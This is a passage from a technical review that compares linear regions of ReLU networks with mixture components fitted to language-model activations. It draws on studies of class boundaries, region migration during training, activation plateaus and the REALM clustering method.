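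Another of their experiments weakens the case for regions as units of meaning. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes data as sums of a few non-negative directions, to the activations in layer 4 and extracted 64 directions. They then checked which pattern clusters contained the activations most closely aligned with each direction. Most directions had a single meaning. A direction passes through many regions, so the network must process it in much the same way in each of them. A mixture component can therefore cross region boundaries without changing what it represents.

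*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) recommends clustering the normal inputs of a ReLU network by activation pattern, and treats two inputs as close if they turn on almost the same units.

### Boundaries between classes

Clusters of patterns don't show where the boundaries are. Black and colleagues predicted that there would be more boundaries between classes than within them, and tested this on InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. For each pair of images, they counted the units whose states differed, from a chosen layer up to the output, and divided by the Euclidean distance between the two activations. Dividing by distance matters because activations of images from different classes are further apart, so the path between them would cross more boundaries even if the boundaries were evenly spread.

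Pairs from the same class had a slightly lower density of boundaries. The gap was much too consistent to be due to chance ($t=-14.7$), and it grew in later layers. An untrained network showed no such gap.

But dividing by distance may not fully remove the effect of distance. With random later units, the number of differing units would be proportional to the angle $\theta$ between two activations, while the distance between activations of equal length is proportional to $2\sin(\theta/2)$. The ratio of the two rises with the angle, and is 5 percent higher at 60 degrees and 11 percent higher at 90 degrees than for nearly parallel activations. Pairs from different classes could thus have a higher density even if training had put no extra boundaries between them.

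The untrained network doesn't rule this out, because its activations are untrained too. Black and colleagues noticed that their untrained network sent different inputs to nearly the same output, so its pairs may hardly have differed in angle in the later layers. Randomising only the later layers would be a better control.

Black and colleagues' last prediction was that boundaries would be dense where scaling up an activation changes the classifier's answer. Scaling keeps the activation's direction the same, but the answer eventually changes. They found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway between the activation and the origin. The shell also appeared in random directions and was absent in an untrained network. In the outward direction, however, boundaries became sparser even though the predicted class changed many times.

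Inside a single region, every class score is an affine function of the scaling factor $t$. If two classes have the scores $t+3$ and $2t$, the second overtakes the first at $t=3$ without any unit switching on or off. A decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, therefore does not have to be a region boundary, although the two often lie close together.

Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, avoided the problem with distance by counting the boundaries along straight segments between points in the input space, before and after training. The endpoints don't move, so any change in the count must come from the network.

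They also located every crossing exactly. Hamming distance can miss some because, as Gaines and Bi point out, a bent boundary can cross the same path more than once. If it crosses twice, the unit has the same state at both ends and adds nothing to the Hamming distance.

For a random network, Özkan and Hirsch derived the expected number of crossings. In the first layer, it follows from the angle between the endpoints, as for random hyperplanes through the origin, once each input has an extra constant coordinate for the bias. The formula for later layers is approximate and improves as the layers get wider. Their data were 569 breast tumours described by 30 features, and their main network had two hidden layers of 64 units. For this network before training, the formula predicted 47.1 crossings between two malignant tumours and 71.0 between a malignant and a benign one. The measured averages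 were 46.5 and 70.6.

Training then changed the counts in opposite directions:

| Segment between | Two hidden layers | Three hidden layers | Last of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| two malignant tumours | −24.1% | −27.3% | −48.5% |
| two benign tumours | −22.5% | −25.9% | −45.1% |
| a malignant and a benign tumour | +18.6% | +15.5% | +30.5% |
| two random points | −4.3% | −9.2% | −17.7% |

The changes for tumours had the same sign in all 50 combinations of data split and random initialisation. In the three-layer network, the first layer's counts changed by less than 8 percent, so most of the reorganisation took place in the later layers. Almost every crossing changed the network's output function as well as its activation pattern. The counts of these two kinds of change agreed on all but six of 159,100 segments, and Özkan and Hirsch attribute those six to changes in slope too small for their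 test to detect.

This is better evidence than the InceptionV1 gap that training concentrates boundaries between classes, although it comes from one small data set. It also shows that many boundaries remain inside a class. In the two-layer network, the averages after training work out at roughly 35 crossings between two malignant tumours and 84 between tumours of different classes. Training raised the ratio of the second figure to the first from about 1.5 to 2.4.

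### How boundaries move during training

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked the boundaries near individual data points throughout training. Their measure, local complexity, approximates how many boundaries pass through a small neighbourhood of a point. They step forwards and backwards from the point along 25 random perpendicular directions, usually by 0.005, which gives 50 surrounding points. A unit counts if it is on at some of these points and off at others. They repeat the count layer by layer, using the images of the 50 points as the neighbourhood in each layer.

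The average over data points often fell at first. It then rose until the network fitted its training data, and fell again much later. For an MLP with four layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the final fall began after about 10,000 steps.

Humayun and colleagues computed the regions exactly on two-dimensional slices through the input space. Late in training, region boundaries had concentrated around the decision boundary, leaving larger regions around the training images. In one network initialized with unusually large weights, two windows at the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two windows of the same size further away contained 33,273 and 32,018. Later layers contributed more to this pattern than earlier ones.

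They call this region migration. It coincided with better resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. They observed it in convolutional networks, MLPs, and a twelve-layer GPT that predicted the next character in Shakespeare. In the GPT's feed-forward layers, the density near three training examples was visibly lower late in training, especially in the deeper layers. The GPT has smooth activation functions, so the measure counts sign changes there, not true region boundaries.

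However, batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales each unit's weighted sums during training, weakened or removed the migration. This fits an earlier proof that batch normalisation moves boundaries as close to the training data as possible. In a ResNet with batch normalisation trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the local complexity kept rising for as long as Humayun and colleagues trained the network. They have no theory of why migration begins so late.

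A more formal version comes from Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. They add a little Gaussian noise to every bias and define local complexity as the expected density of boundaries at a point, averaged over the data. It is approximately

$$\mathrm{LC}\approx\sum_i \mathbb E\big[\,\|\nabla z_i(x)\|\;\rho_i(z_i(x))\;g_i(x)\,\big].$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is unit $i$'s weighted sum without its bias, and $\rho_i$ is the density of the noisy threshold the sum must exceed. The factor $g_i(x)$ is 1 if the unit can affect the output through active later units, and 0 otherwise. A unit adds most when its sum is close to the threshold and changes quickly with the input. For a single unit with slope 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the density is about 4 at the boundary and 0.5 at a distance of 0.2.

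The gradients in the formula connect local complexity with the shape of the activations. Patel and Montúfar define a layer's local rank as the average number of dimensions in which its weighted sums can move when the input changes slightly. They prove that

$$\mathrm{LC}\;\le\;c\sum_{\ell}\sqrt{\mathrm{LR}_\ell},$$

where $\mathrm{LR}_\ell$ is the local rank of layer $\ell$, and $c$ depends on the input dimension, the noise and the largest gradient. If the constants stay fixed, a network whose layers have low local rank must have few boundaries near its data. Local rank also limits how many factors a mixture component needs to describe the sums from one upstream region. Low-dimensional components and sparse boundaries may therefore occur together because both follow from low-rank maps, without the components' borders lying on any boundary.

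Patel and Montúfar reproduced the late fall on MNIST but left the training dynamics of local complexity as an open problem. *Regime Change Hypothesis* (2026) also describes as an open question how and when activation patterns stabilise during training.

How regions change during training may depend partly on whether the network can learn its task. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) counted regions exactly in networks with three layers of 32 units and two-dimensional inputs. With 5,000 or 10,000 randomly labelled points, the number of regions dropped sharply during training and stayed far below its initial value. With 10,000 points, the network never formed a useful decision boundary. On a learnable data set of two interlocking crescents, the regions became finer during training. Hanin and Rolnick had found only small changes in networks of the same shape.

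*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that decision boundaries lie close to natural inputs within large subspaces, across several architectures and data sets. When region boundaries move "away from the data and towards the decision boundary", an image can thus have few of them in its immediate neighbourhood and still have a decision boundary a short distance away in many directions.

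Gaines and Bi also found that in two image classifiers, the regions containing data were more often unbounded than regions in general, while in a network that predicted house prices they were less often unbounded. They suggest that a classifier may need its complexity between the classes, which leaves much of the data in the outer regions. A regression network has to fit values at the data points themselves. If so, boundaries would gather between groups only in networks trained to tell groups apart.

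### Do regions around data shrink or grow?

He et al. proposed that regions around data shrink during training, while regions far from the data hardly change. This seems to contradict Humayun et al., who found that regions around training points grow late in training.

The timing of the measurements doesn't fully explain the difference. He and colleagues compared an MLP after 10 and 500 epochs, or about 4,700 and 234,000 steps at their batch size. Their second measurement therefore came long after migration began in Humayun and colleagues' MLP. Migration may also be weak in shallow networks. He and colleagues' network had one hidden layer of 50 units. In the shallowest network that Humayun and colleagues tested on MNIST, the final fall appeared only in larger neighbourhoods, and some boundaries remained very close to the training images.

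The two groups also measured different things. He and colleagues picked a random direction and measured the longest stretch of a region along it, while local complexity depends on the boundaries right next to a point. Suppose a data point is at 0 on a line and its region extends from −0.001 to 10. If training moves the boundaries to −1 and 1, the region's length shrinks from about 10 to 2, but local complexity at the point falls because the nearest boundary is now a thousand times further away.

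The evidence also doesn't establish that regions shrink during training. The measured lengths became more concentrated with more training, but that does not mean they became shorter. They were shorter around real digits than around random inputs, but this compares different inputs rather than different stages of training. The low redundancy ratio isn't evidence of shrinking either, because the regions around two images can both grow as long as at least one boundary still separates the images.

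Neither group measured both quantities in the same network, so their results may not contradict each other. For deep classifiers without batch normalisation, the stronger evidence is for fewer boundaries close to the data late in training, because exact computations on two-dimensional slices support this.

### From classes to mixture components

These results support a modest version of the claim that meaningful groups are unions of regions. In the later layers of trained classifiers, inputs of one class occupy many regions with similar patterns, and boundaries are denser between classes than within them. He et al., Black et al., Özkan and Hirsch, and Humayun et al. all found stronger effects in later layers, using four different measures.

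None of these experiments fitted an MFA and checked whether the borders between its components fall where region boundaries are dense. A mixture with hundreds or thousands of components would have to split each class many times, and region migration gives a reason to expect poor agreement at the borders within a class. For example, some people write a 7 with a crossbar and others without. The two styles may form separate clouds of activations, and an MFA would then give each its own component. A region boundary between the styles doesn't help a network classify digits, and any that once lay there may have moved away late in training. Agreement could therefore improve at the borders between classes while it gets worse at the borders within them.

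A language model has to distinguish far more outputs than a digit classifier, so more of its components' borders might matter for its predictions. The only direct evidence on how boundaries move in language models comes from the small character-level GPT, and that experiment didn't compare boundaries with groups of activations.

The evidence that training aligns regions with classes is stronger for upstream regions than for downstream ones. Özkan and Hirsch mostly worked in the input space, as did Humayun and colleagues, so the regions they describe are upstream regions for a mixture fitted to a classifier's last hidden layer. The InceptionV1 test is about downstream regions, and it produced the smallest effect with the least convincing control.

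Migration leaves fewer boundaries near the data, so the local affine map changes less around each training point. This does not establish the other kind of agreement, in which the map stays nearly constant within a component. Humayun and colleagues usually measured this effect within steps of 0.005, while two MNIST images are typically about 10 apart, and a component has to cover many inputs at distances of that order. In Özkan and Hirsch's trained network, even two tumours of the same class were separated by about 35 changes of the map.

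## Language models: fitted mixtures and perturbation tests

Researchers have fitted mixtures to language models' activations and looked for regions in activation space, but in separate studies. Shafran and colleagues fitted large mixtures to recorded activations and tested how a model responds when an activation moves towards a component's centre. Other researchers moved activations along straight or circular paths and recorded where the output changed. They found areas where the output hardly changes, which appear to be much larger than linear regions. Mixture components may match these areas better than they match linear regions, but nobody has published a test of this.

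### Twelve mixtures

Shafran and colleagues used the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. In each model they chose two layers, about one third and two thirds of the way through (layers 8 and 22 in Llama, 6 and 18 in Gemma). At each layer they fitted mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components, twelve mixtures in total. Every component had ten factors, and they fitted each mixture to 100 million activations from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

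The largest mixtures therefore average about 3,000 activations per component, and the smallest average 100,000. If nearly every activation has its own activation pattern, as nearly every image did in He and colleagues' classifiers, an average component in the largest mixtures covers about 3,000 regions in the training sample alone.

The components' initial centres come from running K-means on a random sample of 4 million activations. The loadings start at random values, and all components start with equal weights. Gradient descent then adjusts all these parameters together to increase the likelihood of the activations. Shafran and colleagues also tried two other ways of choosing the initial centres. Drawing them from a normal distribution took 38,880 steps, compared with 28,008 for K-means, and the fitted centres ended up much closer together. Starting from randomly chosen activations was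 slightly faster than K-means but reached a lower likelihood. The same activations can therefore be divided differently from different starting points, while the network's weights define only one set of regions.

A fitted mixture reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum over all its components. Each component contributes its centroid plus an offset within its subspace, weighted by its responsibility for that activation.

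On 10 million activations from Wikipedia, K-means with the same number of clusters had 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of the MFA. K-means has no offsets, so its error is the whole spread of each cluster around its centre. The ten factors therefore describe about a quarter to a third of that spread. A component extends in many more than ten directions and can cross more region boundaries than it would along its ten factors alone.

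SAEs reconstructed the activations better than the mixtures in only eight of the twelve comparisons that Shafran and colleagues report, although they write that SAEs did better in every setting. In layer 8 of Llama, the SAE's error was 0.023, while the three mixtures had errors of 0.004 or 0.005.

### Contents of the components

Some components are narrow, covering a single token or word pattern, such as "National" in various contexts. Others are broad and cover a theme, such as film genres. Shafran and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini label a sample of components by reading 25 typical contexts for each. Three people also labelled 29 of these components, and their labels all matched GPT-5-mini's. In Gemma, the share of narrow components grew with the size of the mixture. In Llama, most components were still broad even in a mixture of 32,000.

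GPT-5-mini also labelled each loading as semantic or syntactic by comparing the contexts at its two ends. Broad components had more semantic loadings, and narrow components had more syntactic ones. These labels are less reliable because human annotators agreed only weakly with one another, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

One theme often extends over several components. For 670 components from the 8,000-component mixtures, GPT-5-mini judged whether the three components with the nearest centres had the same theme. At least one did in 61 percent of cases, at least two in 36 percent, and all three in 20 percent. Shafran and colleagues do not report the rate for randomly chosen components, so it is unclear how much of this overlap comes from lenient judging. One group of neighbouring components is about emotions, with separate components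 for happiness and surprise. Some borders between components therefore separate different themes, while others only subdivide one. Region boundaries are more likely to be dense where the theme changes.

For a comparison with SAEs, the researchers decomposed 50 activations with each method and computed an "interpretability fraction":

$$\mathrm{IF}(x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal I}\|v_i\|}{\sum_i\|v_i\|}.$$

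The vectors $v_i$ add up to the reconstruction, and $\mathcal I$ contains those that make sense in the activation's context. The MFAs averaged 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29.

This gap is partly due to the number of vectors. An MFA has only a centroid and an offset, whereas an SAE has a vector for every active latent. If the centroid is three times as long as the offset, an interpretable centroid is enough for a score of 0.75. The criteria also differed. For an SAE latent, a language model checked whether its published description fitted the context. For an offset, graduate students checked whether the activation's nearest neighbours within the component shared a concept that the farthest points lacked. The high fraction shows that people can make sense of the components, but k-means clusters might score well too, and the measure doesn't depend on what the later layers do with the activation.

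### Localization and steering

The causal tests do involve the later layers. Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from MIB, a benchmark for methods that locate information inside language models. In each task, a method has to isolate the part of the activation that holds a particular variable, and it scores well if changing that part changes the model's behaviour as intended. The variables in RAVEL are an entity's continent, country and language. In MCQA, which uses multiple-choice questions, the variable is a pointer to the position of the right answer.

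For this test, the researchers fitted small mixtures to the benchmark's training prompts instead of using the twelve large ones. The small mixtures had 25 or 50 components for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA. The researchers then used labelled examples to learn which components and local coordinates to intervene on. The table compares the results (in percent) with those from PCA, SAEs and DAS, a supervised method that searches directly for the relevant subspace.

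| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
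| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat the SAEs in every comparison, and it also beat DAS on the continent task. Two further experiments tested whether these results depended on dividing the space into components. Shafran and colleagues first restricted the interventions in Gemma to the centroids. The RAVEL scores changed little (86, 64 and 59 percent), but MCQA fell from 80 to 39 percent. The answer pointer therefore varies within components. They also replaced the mixture with a single factor analyzer that had as many factors as one component. The single analyzer matched the mixture on RAVEL but reached only 35 percent on MCQA in both models.

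RAVEL therefore gives no evidence that the model depends on the division, since one subspace for the whole space works equally well. MCQA is weaker evidence than it appears, because PCA also uses a single set of directions everywhere, and it scored close to the mixture in Gemma and above it in Llama. The single factor analyzer may have failed because it had too few directions (at most 50), so its failure doesn't show that the task needs separate components.

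For steering, the researchers used the large mixtures again. They replaced an activation $x$ with $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\mu$, which moves it part of the way to a centroid $\mu$, and had the model continue the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the component's concept. For each centroid, the researchers kept the value of $\alpha$ with the best combined score. In Gemma, the median score was about twice that of SAE features. In Llama, it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than steering with either centroids or SAE features.

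When they instead added the centroid to the activation, the way one adds an SAE direction, the average score in Gemma fell from 0.24 to 0.12. So a centroid seems to work as a location, with the later layers responding to activations near it. The experiment does not show where the area with this effect ends, which we would need to know to compare it with the network's regions.

Neither the main text nor the appendices compare any component with the states of feed-forward units, with linear regions, or with the Jacobian.

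### Stable regions

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in the interim research report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated early activations from GPT-2 Small in random directions. The output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution showed no such flat area. Heimersheim and Mendel called these flat areas activation plateaus, which are also known as stable regions.

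Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for the edges of these areas in models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For two prompts, they recorded the activations $A$ and $B$ at the last token after the first layer. They then ran the rest of the model on 50 points along the line from $A$ to $B$ and measured how far the final activation had moved:

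$$d(\alpha)=\|F(A)-F(A+\alpha(B-A))\|,$$

where $F$ stands for all the later layers. Stable regions are therefore a property of the downstream layers, like downstream linear regions.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very". As $\alpha$ grew, $d$ stayed almost flat, jumped once and was flat again. The model's preference between the two prompts' most likely next words followed a similar curve, so the jump corresponds to a change in what the model predicts. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the two activations lie in different stable regions and that the path crosses a single boundary.

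For similar prompts, such as a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly a straight line. The researchers take this to mean that both activations lie in the same stable region. However, they divided each curve by its final value, so the curves don't show how much the output changed overall. Models with random weights also produced nearly straight lines, although they have no stable regions.

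Janiak and colleagues also found that, among many pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs with the smoothest curves consistently had the same last token, while those with the sharpest jumps had different ones. After only one layer, an activation probably still depends heavily on its own token, so these stable regions may mainly separate one token from another. If so, they resemble the narrow components more than the broad ones.

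Stable regions develop during training. With 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, the curves became steadily sharper as training went on. The sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. Larger models had sharper curves in both families. Two-dimensional slices through the activation space of OLMo-7B changed from a smooth gradient into patches with distinct edges, and some patches later seemed to split.

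A mixture could partly agree with linear regions even without training, because activation patterns follow the geometry of the data even in a random network. Agreement with stable regions would be harder to explain by data geometry alone, because randomising the later layers should remove those regions.

### Gates that change sign along the path

Janiak and colleagues compared stable regions with linear regions in Qwen2-0.5B by counting how many of the last layer's 4,864 gates had opposite signs at the two ends of a path. The model's feed-forward layers use SwiGLU, so the sign of a gate only approximates an on/off state. Typically, hundreds or thousands of gates had changed sign, although the output had jumped only once. They conclude that stable regions are much larger than linear regions, but describe their evidence as indirect.

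They also call the count a weak lower bound on the number of boundaries the path crosses. The last layer contains only about 4 percent of the gates after the first layer, and a gate that switches twice isn't counted.

The count may be too high as evidence about the size of stable regions, though, because it doesn't show where on the path the gates switch. The input to the last layer also moves little while the output is flat, and then jumps. Most of that layer's gates probably change sign during the jump, at the border between two stable regions rather than inside either one.

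In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) counted the units in GPT-2 Large that changed sign at each step of a path, and divided that count by the distance the layer's input had moved. This density of boundaries rose moderately where the output jumped, and did so fairly consistently across layers. It didn't rise elsewhere on the path or for a pair of prompts without plateaus.

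Suppose a layer's input covers 80 percent of its total distance during the jump and boundaries are twice as dense there. The jump then accounts for $1.6/(1.6+0.2)$, or 89 percent, of the sign changes. Out of 1,000 sign changes, about 110 fall on the two flat stretches. The first layers after the starting point should have more sign changes on the flat stretches, because their input moves at a steadier rate. A stable region can therefore still contain many linear regions, but fewer than one would guess from the total count.

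The claim that components are unions of regions is informative only if the components' borders fall where region boundaries are dense. Given the rise in density, a component that matched a stable region would meet this condition. But that result comes from a few example prompts in one model with smooth activation functions, and it may not hold more widely. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest repeating the measurement in the OPT models, which use ReLU.

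They also traced the plateaus to the feed-forward layers. When they froze the outputs of these layers at their average over the path, the plateaus disappeared, while freezing the attention layers made little difference. The plateaus became sharper with each additional layer between where they changed the activation and where they measured the effect. The Jacobians of the feed-forward layers were large at the jump and small on the plateaus.

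A Jacobian can be small without being constant. Two local maps with a Frobenius norm of 0.1 can point in completely different directions, but their matrices differ by at most 0.2, which is small if the norm reaches 5 at the jump. Components that stay inside stable regions would therefore score well on a measure of how much the local maps vary, even if they contain thousands of activation patterns.

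### Later perturbation experiments

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved activations along circles centered on the origin, which keeps their length constant, and measured how fast the resulting activations moved a few layers later. The layers compress the space where this speed is low and stretch it where it is high. On a circle through two natural activations, each lay in its own low-speed basin, with a barrier of higher speed between them.

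They repeated this with artificial activations drawn from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones. Pairs of these generally shared one basin. A classifier using only barrier height separated natural from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, which is the probability that a random natural pair has a higher barrier than a random artificial one. The barriers therefore depend on more than the overall mean and covariance. A mixture describes much more of the distribution than a single Gaussian, but Finlayson and colleagues did not test one.

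They come closest to such a test with groups defined by language. At layer 16 of Llama, they averaged the activations of Wikipedia documents in English, Chinese and Greek, and mapped the speed in the directions between these averages. Each language had a basin, English had the largest, and every example activation they plotted fell in its own language's basin.

Moving an English activation to the lowest-speed point of the neighbouring basin also steered the model towards Chinese more reliably than moving it by a fixed step. On text unlike that used for tuning, the model's most likely next token was Chinese 77.9 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent for the best fixed step. The basins are therefore somewhat related to the model's output. But these groups came from labels, and the mixtures fitted to Llama have thousands of much finer components.

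The number of stable regions is also hard to determine. In the language maps, one basin contains activations from a whole language, but two randomly chosen activations usually each have their own basin. Nonaka (2026), in *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, proposes defining a plateau as the connected set of points around an activation whose outputs lie within a chosen distance of that activation's output. A larger distance gives larger plateaus, so the number of stable regions depends explicitly on the distance chosen, much as the number of components depends on the choice of $K$.

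Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured the shape of the plateaus at an early layer of six models. They perturbed activations in directions that stand for a concept, such as the average difference between matching sentences with "he" and "she". They also tried combinations of two such directions. Let $u$ and $v$ be the sizes of the perturbation in the two directions, each divided by the size that takes the activation off the plateau on its own. The edge of the plateau then followed

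$$|u|^p+|v|^p=1,$$

with $p$ at about 2.3. For random directions and principal components, $p$ was about 2.

With $p=2$ the plateau's edge is an ellipse, like the contours of a Gaussian. With $p=2.3$ and equal amounts of both directions, the edge lies only about 5 percent further out, so the Gaussian shape is only a minor obstacle to a match. Orientation could be a bigger obstacle. The output changes sooner in the concept directions than in random ones, so a plateau is relatively short there. A component is longest along its loadings, which in broad components often separate meanings, so it may be longest in directions where the plateau is short.

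One of the six models was Gemma-2-9B. Janiak and colleagues had found stable regions in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, so either some Gemma models have them and others don't, or the result depends on the method. This matters because half of the twelve mixtures come from Gemma-2-2B, which none of these perturbation experiments tested.

### Could components match stable regions?

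Components may match stable regions better than they match linear regions. Components and stable regions are both large enough to contain many linear regions. Stable regions separate prompts with different last tokens, and many components concentrate on one token. Steering also works best when it treats the centroid as a location to move the activation towards, which we would expect if moving there took the activation into another stable region.

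A component may contain several stable regions, which are areas where the model's output hardly changes. In the component for "National", one loading promotes words such as "Historic" and "Register", another promotes "League" and "Football", and a third promotes "Congress" and "Committee". The model would therefore predict different next words in different parts of the component. This example isn't conclusive, because the steps along these loadings may have gone beyond the component's usual range. But the MCQA result also shows that information the model uses can vary within a component.

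Shafran and colleagues have released their mixtures for Llama-3.1-8B, so the hypothesis can be tested directly on that model. The test should start with layer 8 and then move to layer 22, because plateaus are sharper when more layers follow. It could use the equal-angle pairs suggested earlier for testing region boundaries. If the hypothesis is right, the output should jump more often between components than within them, and this difference should be larger than it is for K-means clusters.

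The jump should also occur where the responsibility passes from one component to the other, but this can easily happen by chance. For example, if two round components have equal weights and equal noise, and their centres are 20 standard deviations apart, the log odds of the first component are $200(1-2\alpha)$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from its centre to the other. Its responsibility falls from 99 to 1 percent within 2.3 percent of the path, exactly in the middle, and is flat elsewhere, whatever the later layers do. The jumps in the output also tend to be near the middle, so the two would coincide even if they were unrelated. Only pairs whose components differ enough in weight or spread to put the border well away from the middle can provide evidence.

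Another test would draw artificial activations from a single component and check whether they lie in the same basin as natural activations from that component. In a similar test for SAEs, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) built artificial activations by adding up latents and found weaker plateaus around them than around real activations. If samples from an MFA component had plateaus as strong as those of real activations, the component would describe more than where activations lie. If the plateaus were weaker, the ten factors and the noise term would be leaving out something that the later layers respond to.

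## Mixtures built from a network's activation patterns

Researchers can cluster a network's activation patterns directly, instead of fitting a mixture to its activations and then checking it against the regions. Each cluster is then a union of regions by construction, and a separate linear model can describe the inputs in each cluster. So far, researchers have built such mixtures for small image classifiers and networks trained on tabular data, but not for language models.

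### Exact explanations for single regions

The simplest approach keeps every region separate. OpenBox, which Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, rewrites a classifier as a set of linear classifiers, one for each region. It explains a prediction by the features that dominate the linear classifier for the input's region. Chu and colleagues want explanations to be exact (equivalent to the network's own computation) and consistent (similar for similar inputs). OpenBox is exact everywhere, and all inputs in one region share an explanation, but similar inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between regions can have very different explanations. In the small network with output $\max(0,v)$, the output near $(2.4,\,1)$ is zero and depends on neither coordinate, while near $(2.6,\,1)$ it is $2x-5$ and depends on $x$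 alone.

Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, avoid listing the regions. Their method, ReLU Region Reasoning, runs an input through the network, records which units are on, and computes the exact local affine map for that pattern. They also counted the regions that contained data, in networks with one hidden layer of 8 units and in networks with three hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 units:

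| Data set | Regions with training data, one layer | Three layers | Test inputs in the largest region, one layer | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 12 | 35 | 47% | 27% |
| Diabetes survey | 14 | 1,456 | 67% | 5% |
| Spam emails | 195 | 1,981 | 11% | 4% |

The deeper networks also had more units, so depth may not be the only reason for the growth. In the three-layer spam network, the test emails occupied 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training email. On MNIST, the images occupied between 9,921 and 9,996 regions in networks that took pixels directly as input, or nearly one region per image. There are then about as many explanations as inputs, and although each explanation is exact, none describes how the network treats a whole group of inputs.

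### Grouping patterns with REALM

Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, merge regions into a few dozen clusters, which they call regimes. They begin by training a deep network, the teacher. They then train a student with a single wide hidden layer to imitate it, a procedure known as distillation. For regression, the student minimises

$$0.7\,\|f_S(x)-f_T(x)\|^2+0.3\,\|f_S(x)-y\|^2,$$

where $f_S$ and $f_T$ are the outputs of student and teacher and $y$ is the correct answer. The student therefore learns partly from the teacher and partly from the data.

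Cheng and colleagues cluster the student's patterns because distances between very long patterns are unreliable, and because they expect one hidden layer to produce a manageable number of regions. The second reason is doubtful, since their student for tabular data has 256 hidden units, and with eight input features, 256 hyperplanes in general position make about $4\times10^{14}$ regions. The teacher has 320 units in two layers, and Hanin and Rolnick's bound on its number of regions is only about six times the student's, if the constant $T$ is the same for both networks.

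The next step reduces each of the student's $n$ hidden units to its on/off state $s_j$ and assigns the resulting pattern to one of $K$ centroids. The distance to centroid $\mu_k$ is

$$D_k=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[1+(\omega-1)s_j\big]\,(s_j-\mu_{k,j})^2 .$$

With $\omega>1$, a mismatch counts for more if the unit is on. The responsibilities follow from the distances:

$$\pi_k=\frac{e^{-\beta D_k}}{\sum_i e^{-\beta D_i}}.$$

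The inverse temperature $\beta$ determines how sharp the assignments are. It starts at 1 and rises during training so that the centroids can settle before the assignments become nearly all-or-nothing.

Four units and two centroids are enough to see how this works:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Centroid A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Centroid B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

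For A, the squared differences add up to 0.05 over the two active units and 0.50 over the two inactive ones. For B, they add up to 0.37 and 0.02. Without extra weight on active units, B is closer, with a distance of 0.0975 compared with 0.1375 for A. With $\omega=2$, the distances are $(2\times0.05+0.50)/4=0.15$ for A and $(2\times0.37+0.02)/4=0.19$ for B, so the pattern is assigned to A. A's responsibility for the pattern is 51 percent at $\beta=1$, 88 percent at $\beta=50$ and 99.8 percent at $\beta=150$.

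Cheng and colleagues set the maximum $\beta$ at 150 for tabular data, but it grows by only 2 percent per epoch and training lasts at most 200 epochs, so under these settings it never gets much above 52. For images, $\beta$ grows by 10 percent per epoch and can reach its maximum of 100 or 300 within about 60 epochs.

The distances depend on an input only through its activation pattern, so all inputs in one of the student's regions have the same responsibilities. The borders between clusters therefore run along the hyperplanes of the student's units.

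With the clusters fixed, Cheng and colleagues fit one linear model to each and average the models' predictions, weighted by responsibility. In regression, this average is an affine function within each region of the student. A LASSO penalty on the absolute size of each coefficient is meant to set unimportant coefficients to zero. When a cluster has too few inputs, they add artificial ones and label them with the teacher.

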